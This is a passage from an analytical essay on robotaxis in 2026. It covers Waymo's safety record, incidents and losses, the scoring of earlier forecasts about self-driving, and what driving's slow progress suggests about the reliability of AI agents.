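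Tesla hopes that enough data and a good enough network will let it overtake companies that started earlier. Waymo denies this, and its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, since a shortcut would cancel its head start, but the record so far supports Waymo's view.

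Amazon's Zoox was the only other American company carrying passengers without staff on board at the start of 2026. Its vehicles have no steering wheel. Brooks found that it operated in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco and gave free rides to people who had applied. He judged it to be about two years behind Waymo.

Brooks thinks that if both Waymo and Zoox failed, Americans would have to shelve robotaxis for many years, because nobody else could raise the capital. That may be true of the United States, but China has its own industry. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 in its busiest week that October. Waymo had announced the same weekly figure that spring. Pony.ai had roughly 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, and WeRide was running cars without staff on board in Abu Dhabi and China. These are the companies' own figures,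 and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide don't publish crash or remote-assistance data as detailed as California's.

### How safe the cars are

The largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the study found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections than would be expected with human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's safety researchers wrote the study, so the company paid for it and supplied the mileage. They took human crash rates from police reports on ordinary streets in the same cities and adjusted them for unreported crashes. They compared 11 types of crash separately, including collisions with pedestrians and with cars crossing a junction.

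Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon with no post at Waymo, later independently analysed the company's own published data on nearly 100 million miles and found 91 per cent fewer serious crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, again working with Waymo's staff, compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same postal districts. It found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Liability claims depend on who was at fault, so this comparison does not penalise a car for being hit from behind.

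An effect this large, found with both police and insurance records, is unlikely to come entirely from the choice of benchmark. Still, some independent transport researchers remain unconvinced. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a sober person in a new car. The 56-million-mile study also left out freeways, where Waymo later had some of its worst trouble.

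None of these studies provides much evidence about deaths. At the average American rate, Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles would have produced about two fatal crashes, and its cars have been involved in at least one. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a driverless car to January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. These counts are too low to distinguish a fleet much safer than human drivers from an average one.

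### School buses, roadworks and police officers

Waymo's cars have had the most trouble with situations that arise only now and then. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 for a software update that it had already installed. (A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a defect, and the cars usually stay on the road.)

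The update may not have worked. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the known incidents had happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes a separate National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation into how the cars behave around school buses.

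Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 and returned at the end of July, more than two months later. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The state called them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

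Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and said those incidents had caused no crashes or injuries. The other recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

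Roadworks and police officers directing traffic are among the edge cases that pessimists had in mind in 2018, and the best system in the industry still sometimes mishandles them after 200 million miles. The pessimists were right that these cases would remain difficult, but wrong that a company would have to solve them before it could carry half a million passengers a week. It is also unclear how much these failures count against neural networks, because Waymo has not said whether the fault lay in a trained network, an outdated map or the layer that checks the network's decisions.

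### Empty miles and losses

California requires robotaxi companies to file quarterly data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the data for the third quarter of 2026. Some of the second-quarter figures below are calculated from Hubbard's percentages.

| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
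| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average ride (miles) | 3.93 | 4.25 |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Remote-assistance stops per 100 rides | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

Rides fell by 3 per cent in the quarter, while the cars drove 18 per cent further. Weekly rides rose from about 288,000 in July and August to a record 357,000 in September. Hubbard links the summer dip to the absence of freeway routes. September's total was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier but only 8 per cent above the best week in April, so growth in Waymo's largest market had slowed sharply.

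Hubbard suggests that the extra empty driving occurred because the fleet had outgrown demand, cars were preparing for new territory, and cars were poorly distributed while freeways were reopening. A study that Uber and Lyft commissioned in 2019 estimated that human ride-hailing drivers had no passenger for 38 to 46 per cent of their miles in six American regions. Waymo's 47.9 per cent is slightly above that range, and Waymo, unlike Uber, owns its cars and pays for their wear.

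The fall in collisions is good news, although the state counts any contact, however slight, and one quarter is a short period.

Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profits separately but includes them in a segment called Other Bets, with several smaller ventures. The segment lost $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.24 billion a year earlier, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi*. In the third quarter it lost $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion, on revenue of $372 million, according to Infobae. If Waymo accounted for all of that loss and carried 500,000 passengers a week, it lost about $315 on each ride. Much of this is the cost of developing the software and opening new cities, which would shrink per ride as the service grew. There is no sign of that yet, because losses have been rising faster than revenue.

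In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. In October it borrowed $5 billion, its first debt, from lenders that included PIMCO and Blackstone. Lenders expect repayment even if the company does not become a great success, so the loan is a slightly better sign of confidence than the share sale, though it may also reflect confidence in Alphabet.

### Do cars that ask for help drive themselves?

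Every company that has run robotaxis in American cities has had remote staff whom the cars could consult. Brooks considers this a decisive objection to calling the cars self-driving, because he thinks people in 2018 understood the term to mean a car that went where its passenger told it to with no further human input. He argues that a car that sometimes needs instructions from a remote person looks like Level 4 to an onlooker but is "somewhat less than that in reality". Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time, and Brooks wrote that this was not driverless. He assumed the same of Waymo in the absence of a clear statement to the contrary.

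A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 strengthened Brooks's case. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request for a "confirmation check" first. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. The company later said that it had introduced the checks out of caution when the fleet was small, and that it would now let the cars act more decisively. Brooks replied that Waymo was removing a safety feature because it had too few people to support it. He also noted that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open.

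Andrej Karpathy, who used to run AI at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that robotaxi companies had in a sense moved the person out of sight rather than removed them. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos cites the interview to argue that Waymo's cars are not fully autonomous.

Waymo says its staff advise the car, which does the driving itself. SAE's standard supports this, because it separates remote assistance, in which a person gives information or suggests a path, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes. The car has to handle emergencies alone because there is no time to ask for advice. Mistakes in emergencies can kill people, and the safety studies measure this part of driving. Brooks later said that his 2018 definition excluded a "remote driver offering control inputs". Advice about which way to go around a lorry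 is a borderline case of that.

The looser meaning comes naturally, and Brooks himself used it at first. He took three Cruise rides one evening in 2022 and called the service "truly driverless" at the time, then tightened the description after he learned about the remote staff. Waymo's service also meets the conditions Brooks set in 2019 for an autonomous taxi.

How often the cars need help matters more than the label, because it determines what the service costs. Brooks had heard that it was every few miles. According to California's data, the cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or once every 206 miles. The two figures may not be comparable, since a car might get a quick confirmation without stopping. If the California figure is roughly right, each car stops for help less than once a day. Assuming five minutes per stop, which is a guess, about 0.3 per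 cent of the fleet would be waiting at any moment. Templeton had suggested in 2020 that 0.5 per cent would be bearable. On average, then, remote staff are a small part of the cost of a service that is losing billions. But demand is uneven, as the power cut showed. A citywide fault leaves a thousand cars needing help at once, and the company must either employ enough people for that hour or accept jammed streets.

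### Scoring the dated forecasts

Brooks reviewed his predictions again on 1 January 2026 and judged that they had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

| Brooks's prediction of 2018 | His comment by January 2026 | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021 | Has not happened, because staff intervene remotely | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
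| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major city, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo's service "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but with humans in the loop | Open to anyone in San Francisco since 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities, in cars that people also drive, no earlier than 2025 | Unlikely before 2050 | Waymo is in more than ten cities, but with dedicated cars |
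| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities, no earlier than 2028 | Will not happen by then | 14 metropolitan areas, or 15 if San José counts separately |
| A freeway lane for driverless cars only, no earlier than 2021 | None | None |

A forecast that something will come "no earlier than" a given year is wrong only if it comes sooner, so a cautious forecaster can often be right. Brooks's prediction about free choice of stops is the real test, and in the ordinary sense of its words it was wrong by eight years. He concedes that existing services resemble what he described, but does not count the prediction as a miss because the cars rely on remote staff. He has a point that the cars sometimes refuse to stop at his door, where a human driver would. But his original wording did not mention remote staff, and it allowed for a service confined to part of a city.

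His prediction about the 50 cities is safer. In January he calculated that Waymo would have to double its number of cities in 2026 and then quintuple it in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo had nearly tripled the number by September, but would still have to more than triple it again by the end of 2027.

Piekniewski's most accurate forecast was about Tesla. He predicted in 2019 that there would most likely be no fully autonomous Teslas through at least 2023, and he was right. He also expected no company to have anything "really usable by 2025", but Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. He had thought that, without a scientific breakthrough, only slow services in tightly bounded places such as a campus would be possible. Waymo's cars do stay within a boundary, but the one around Phoenix encloses 350 square miles, and in 2025 they were taking some passengers onto freeways. Waymo was selling driverless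 rides in San Francisco in 2023, before it had adopted most of its newer neural networks, so those networks would not explain that service even if he counted them as the breakthrough.

He was wrong to suspect that Waymo's 2020 funding round might be the last big one for a long time, as the company has raised more than $20 billion since. His half-serious guess that its valuation would reach zero by 2021 was also wrong. His view of its finances has been more accurate. He said in 2018 that Waymo would run its cars at a massive loss for perhaps another ten years, for as long as Google would pay. Eight years later the loss is still massive, and no company has met either of his conditions for success, which were making a profit and operating without remote staff.

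Templeton had outlined a scenario in which at least three American companies would race to be first in each attractive city around 2024. The rapid expansion came in 2026 instead, and Waymo was almost the only company involved.

Piekniewski's most dramatic forecast, that Waymo would be "done" if one of its cars hit and killed somebody, has not been tested. The federal inquiries that the press listed in November 2026 concerned school buses and the injured child in Santa Monica, not a death caused by a Waymo. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company plans for when such a death happens, not whether. The Daily Dot's *So clearly evil* reported the remark and the anger it provoked. Cruise, the nearest precedent, gives the forecast mixed support. It never recovered from a crash that its victim survived, but it had also misled its regulator and depended on a parent company that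 was tired of paying.

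## Whether trouble with driving predicts trouble elsewhere

Robotaxis came years late, but deep learning flourished anyway. A pessimist of 2018 could still call that luck and say that trouble with cars had been a good reason to expect trouble elsewhere. To defend that view, they would need an argument connecting driving with other tasks. Rodney Brooks made the most careful one, though he wasn't predicting an AI winter.

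### Brooks's lower bound

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, his post of May 2019, Brooks used the delays to put a date on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a machine with human-level abilities. His argument has two premises:

- A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car as a person can.
- Unrestricted driving by machines is 30 to 50 years away.

It follows that human-level intelligence is at least 30 to 50 years away, or 2049 at the earliest. In a reply to a reader, Brooks explained that driving is one of the many abilities in the set that makes up general intelligence, so no machine can have the whole set before a machine can drive. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

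If the premises are true, they rule out the boldest forecasts of the time. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37 per cent of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil was predicting 2029. But Brooks also called the 18 experts in a book by Martin Ford "wildly optimistic" on average, and their average date was 2099, thirty years after the end of his range. The premises set only a lower bound, so they can't show that a later date is too early. For that claim he relied on a further belief, that general intelligence lies far beyond driving, but he did not estimate the gap. He was one of the 18 and had answered 2200. He had since moved to 2300, and told a reader that he chose the year to show how inane such dates were.

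The premise that an AGI could drive is close to a definition. One reader doubted it because driving seems to depend more on reflex than on reasoning. Brooks answered that a system unable to do what people can be taught to do is not as general as a person, so it isn't AGI. This makes the premise hard to dispute but narrows the conclusion, which would not cover a program that did all the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers but could not drive, even though such a program could make its investors rich.

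The date has much weaker support. It rests on Chris Urmson's remark about 30 to 50 years, which Brooks read as a forecast for Level 5. Urmson was describing how long the cars would take to spread, and they can start spreading as soon as the technology works somewhere. Americans keep their cars so long that replacing them would take decades even if the technology worked everywhere tomorrow. Brooks told the reader who objected that the early services would be restricted ones whose cars could stop when confused. He was right about that, and right to doubt another of Urmson's estimates, tens of thousands of cars within five years. But none of the remarks quoted in the exchange gives a date for Level 5.

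Brooks had his own grounds for the premise. He told another reader that he thought Urmson was optimistic about true Level 5, and that self-driving would arrive in that period only where people had modified the roads. This is an informed opinion from someone with a good record on near-term dates, but it carries less weight than the evidence the post claimed to have, an admission by an insider with every reason to promise more.

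Nobody has a Level 5 car in late 2026, so the premise has held so far. Waymo's services don't contradict it because they are Level 4. But the companies that missed their deadlines in 2018–2020 had mostly promised Level 4 services too. If the argument uses Level 4 instead of Level 5, it remains valid, but the bound becomes October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, and a bound that early rules out nothing of interest.

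Someone with strong reasons to expect AGI by 2035 should reverse Brooks's argument and conclude that machines will be able to drive anywhere by then, and that his date for driving is wrong. In 2019 it was more sensible to reason from driving to AGI, as Brooks did. Engineers had been working on driving for decades and knew where it was hard, whereas he could find no plan for reaching AGI in the papers of the people predicting it.

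Even if both premises are true, the argument can't support a forecast of an AI winter. General intelligence will arrive only when its slowest part does. If driving is that part, general intelligence will be late, but the other parts can arrive at any time, as GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 did in 2020, and investors can earn money from them long before general intelligence exists. Delays in self-driving cars would predict trouble with text or proteins only if driving were easier than those tasks, or if the same fault held all of them back.

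### Moravec's paradox

Concluding that a method which can't drive also can't translate between twenty languages assumes that the same tasks are easy for machines and people. Driving looks easier because most teenagers can learn it in a few months, while hardly anyone can translate between that many languages.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the 1980s that trouble with seeing and moving does not predict trouble with reasoning. He observed that computers could be made to play draughts or pass intelligence tests like an adult with comparatively little trouble, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was extremely hard. Piekniewski had used this paradox to dismiss AI's successes at games. The usual explanation is that sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing the effort,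 while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

Andrej Karpathy used a similar example in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so most of that skill must be built in. A learner driver likewise starts lessons with inherited eyesight and balance, and sixteen years' practice at guessing what other people are about to do, so the lessons are only a small part of the training.

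The gap is still visible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the 2026 AI Index's finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, while scores on software benchmarks are rising fast. But the paradox describes particular machines, and it has exceptions. People recognise faces and speech without effort, and machines now do both well. Data probably explains much of the difference, since the internet has many photographs and speech recordings but almost no record of what a hand feels as it folds a shirt.

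The paradox also undermines Piekniewski's use of cars as evidence. If physical skills are exceptionally hard for machines, self-driving cars would have been late whether deep learning was succeeding or failing elsewhere, so their lateness doesn't show which was happening.

### Checking a letter and checking a car

Driving also allows unusually little error, and human drivers, despite their poor reputation, set a very high standard. In 2013, American drivers had 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that death rate is one in about 3.7 million hours, or more than 400 years of nonstop driving.

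Many useful programs are nowhere near that reliable. Suppose a writing assistant drafts replies to letters, and nine drafts in ten are good enough to send. Writing a reply by hand takes ten minutes, and checking a draft takes two. Ten replies take 100 minutes by hand. With the assistant they take 20 minutes of checking plus 10 minutes to rewrite the bad one. In general the assistant saves time when

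p > c / w

where p is the share of good drafts, c is the time needed to check one and w is the time needed to write one. Here the assistant would be worth having at anything above 20 per cent.

Checking a car's driving takes as long as driving, because the checker has to watch the road for the whole trip. So c / w is 1, and even a flawless car saves no time while a person has to check it. Drivers may still pay for the comfort, as Tesla's customers do. A writing assistant can earn money at every stage of its improvement, but a robotaxi business begins to save labour only when nobody is watching continuously, and by then the car has to be about as reliable as a human driver.

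These calculations make the assistant look slightly better than it is, because they assume that the person catches every mistake. If one draft in ten is bad, someone who misses a fifth of the bad ones will send out two bad letters in every hundred. That may be tolerable for thank-you notes but not for legal notices. People also grow complacent when the drafts are usually good, as Uber's safety driver did with a car that usually drove well.

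Time pressure makes the difference larger. The car has about a second to react to the cyclist between the parked vans and can't take the decision back, while a language model can spend minutes on an answer and discard its first attempt. Patel pointed out that a car's need to react quickly also limits the size of its networks. Karpathy thought this roughly right, although he expected that office work done on a huge scale would also be limited by speed.

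### The miles needed for proof

A developer who has built a safe car still has to show that it is safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how much driving this would take. They began with the simplest case, a fleet that has had no fatal crash.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of completing the mile without one. The chance of completing n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the confidence C that its true rate is no higher than F is

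C = 1 − Rⁿ

and therefore

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The human fatality rate, F, is 0.0000000109 per mile. For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3.0 and ln(R) is almost exactly −F, so dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the car was not at fault, because the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault.

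Kalra and Paddock went on to stricter questions and to less severe events.

| What the test has to establish, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
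| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows for a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone. They recommended simulation and pilot services alongside road tests, with regulations that change as evidence comes in. They added that as the cars improved, checking each change would take many millions more miles.

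These figures are for cars that drive everywhere, so a robotaxi limited to city streets needs a different human benchmark. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix long before it had 275 million driverless miles, and its 2026 total of more than 200 million is still short of that. The number of miles needed to prove safety therefore can't explain every missed deadline, but it does explain why a cautious company had to expand slowly and why an outsider in 2018 couldn't settle the argument about safety by asking for the data. The mileage requirements for injuries are easier to meet, and Waymo's published safety case relies on them.

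The developer of the writing assistant needs about 860 test drafts to measure a success rate of roughly 90 per cent to within two percentage points, and a program can produce that many in an afternoon.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Other tasks share some of these features, and Karpathy thinks driving is a good guide to them. He worked at Tesla until 2022, so he saw the delays firsthand. He told Patel that around 2014 a friend took him through Palo Alto in one of Google's cars. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close. The public could not take driverless rides until six years later, and then only in the Phoenix suburbs.

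Brooks recalls being at a conference in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on an autobahn near Munich. In 2025, 38 years later, Waymo was taking some of its passengers onto freeways. Brooks told a reader in 2019 that good average performance is a poor guide to how a system handles edge cases, and that edge cases were the reason deployment was delayed.

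Karpathy calls this the demo-to-product gap and expects it wherever failure has serious consequences. He explains the gap by counting reliability in "nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, 99 per cent is two, and 99.9 per cent is three. He says each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before. By his rough count, Tesla gained two or three in the five years he was there. At that pace, going from 90 per cent to 99.999 per cent would take seven to ten years.

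If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, failures should fall by a constant factor each year, and California's disengagement figures allow a rough check. Between 2017 and 2020, Cruise improved at a rate of about one nine every two years, and Waymo about one every four. These rates have all the faults of disengagement counts, and Waymo's progress was uneven, but they are in the same range as Karpathy's estimate for Tesla, which did not rely on them.

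He applied the lesson to all software agents, including those that write code, and predicted that useful ones would take about a decade. He thought code that protects millions of people's personal records belonged in the same class as driving because errors in it, unlike those in a hobby project, can do a lot of harm.

Patel objected that much of the work on cars went into basic perception and common sense, and that language models now supply a good deal of that ready-made. Putting an agent into a new line of work might then be like taking a finished robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much the models supply, because they still make many mistakes. Waymo's EMMA experiment is some evidence for his doubt, since starting from Gemini reduced the error in the planned path by only about a seventh.

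Patel's other main point was that adding a robotaxi means buying another car, whereas another copy of a program costs very little. Karpathy conceded this entirely, saying that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". This is a large concession, because sensors, depots and city-by-city expansion account for a good part of the time robotaxis took.

Karpathy's own view of agents soon changed. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a later interview, reports that he called December 2025 an inflection point for coding agents, which until then had been "kind of helpful". That was two months after he had forecast a decade for agents. The change is consistent with the march of nines, because a programmer who reviews an agent's work doesn't need many nines from it. But it shows that a tool can become valuable long before it is fully reliable, if somebody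 can check its output quickly.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that ten years is still not much time, and that extra years for adoption lead to the same outcome. On his view, the driving analogy could be accurate about the schedule but have little bearing on that outcome.

### Slow adoption where errors are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a broader lesson from self-driving cars. They argue that methods can advance quickly while building products with them, and getting people to adopt those products, takes longer.

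They compare cars with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improve through a loop. Better software lets a car drive in harder conditions, which yields better data for improving the software. AlphaZero, whose mistakes could not hurt anyone, finished its loop in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades, because companies could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

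Narayanan and Kapoor also have evidence from outside driving. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. They describe a tool sold to American hospitals to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it had trained on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to recognize sepsis that somebody else had detected. The copying version of ChauffeurNet had similarly learned to slow down because the car was already slowing down.

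The 50 cases are weaker support than the hospital tool. Courts, insurers and welfare agencies are slow to adopt most things, so the list can't show how much of the delay comes from the consequences of errors and how much from institutional habits. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. That is a fair criticism of the essay's title. It doesn't undermine the narrower claim about serious errors, which needs support only from cases like hospitals and roads.

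Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. On their account, late robotaxis are evidence of how long it takes to deploy a risky product, and almost no evidence about whether deep learning has stalled. The 2018 writers took the same delays as evidence that it had. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that language models have made it nearly trivial to build a translation program, so the slowness doesn't apply to AI in general.

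### Agents' reliability in 2026

AI agents are the obvious place to test whether the pattern holds outside cars. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how dependably an agent behaves separately from how often it succeeds. They tested 14 models, released over 18 months by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on general office-style tasks and simulated customer service. Each agent did each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

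*New Paper*, a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reports that accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months, while reliability improved only modestly. On one measure, an agent gets full marks for a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and little or nothing if the result varies from run to run. Scores ranged from 30 to 75 per cent. Most agents coped with server crashes but did much worse when the same request was worded differently. On one of the two tests, most could not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance. That is a serious weakness for unattended work, because an agent that can't detect its own failures can't ask for help, whereas a Waymo car can.

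Rabanser and colleagues expect each step from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as the last, which matches Karpathy's rule. They think agents need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliable to work alone where the stakes are high, and doubt that agents are on track to get there. They also list ways they could be wrong. Extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, though they don't believe that projection. Two of the researchers had written *AI as Normal Technology*, so the study is not a fully independent test of that essay, but the team chose its measures before running the experiments. The preprint dates from February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

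*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study from September 2026, examined how agents perform on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right with probability p and can't repair its mistakes completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent a step, it finishes a 100-step job 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Larger models tended to do better per step, but the correlation with size was weak (0.36), and none was perfect on any non-trivial task. Agents' average accuracy also fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a long job to 44 per cent in the last third, and they rarely recovered after making an error.

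On the other hand, agents keep finishing longer jobs, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reported in November. By the same formula, an agent that can handle jobs ten times as long with the same success rate must have gained a nine on every step or learned to fix its own errors. Growth in job length is therefore evidence that agents are gaining nines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a comparison from the 2025 AI Index. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts on a set of AI research tasks when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, found credible improvement in some areas but warned against reading rising test scores as proof that the failures had gone.

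These findings are compatible. Agents are getting more capable quickly, but their ability to work unsupervised is improving more slowly. Self-driving cars followed the same pattern between the perfect demonstration of 2014 and the services of the 2020s. No agent study yet covers enough years to show whether the delay for agents will be as long.

### Tasks that resemble driving

The record of self-driving cars is most useful as a guide to tasks in which a machine acts alone, a rare mistake does serious harm, and checking the work takes about as long as doing it. The table roughly sorts some examples by those features.

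| Task | Checking the work | Consequence of a mistake | How good a guide driving is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that lifts and washes frail patients | Takes as long as doing it | Injury, often permanent | Good |
| Agent that pays bills or runs servers unattended | Nobody checks beforehand | Costly, sometimes reversible | Fair, though proof is cheaper |
| Coding agent with a programmer's review | Much quicker, with automatic tests | Usually fixable before release | Poor |
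| Drafting and translating ordinary letters | Quicker than writing | Embarrassment | Poor |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Slow, but the program rates its own confidence | A wasted experiment | Poor |

The comparison with driving is hardest to judge for unattended agents, because their mistakes can be dangerous like a car's but their reliability is much easier to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent mispays fewer than one bill in 10,000, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 30,000 payments without an error. A company can run those in days against a copy of its accounts, using many machines at once. As with driving, the tests must include the edge cases that the agent will meet in real work, such as strange invoices and fraudulent requests. The delays in driving are therefore a reasonable warning that such an agent will need much longer than its first demonstration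 suggests, but the 275 million miles that the formula requires for cars is a poor guide to how much longer.
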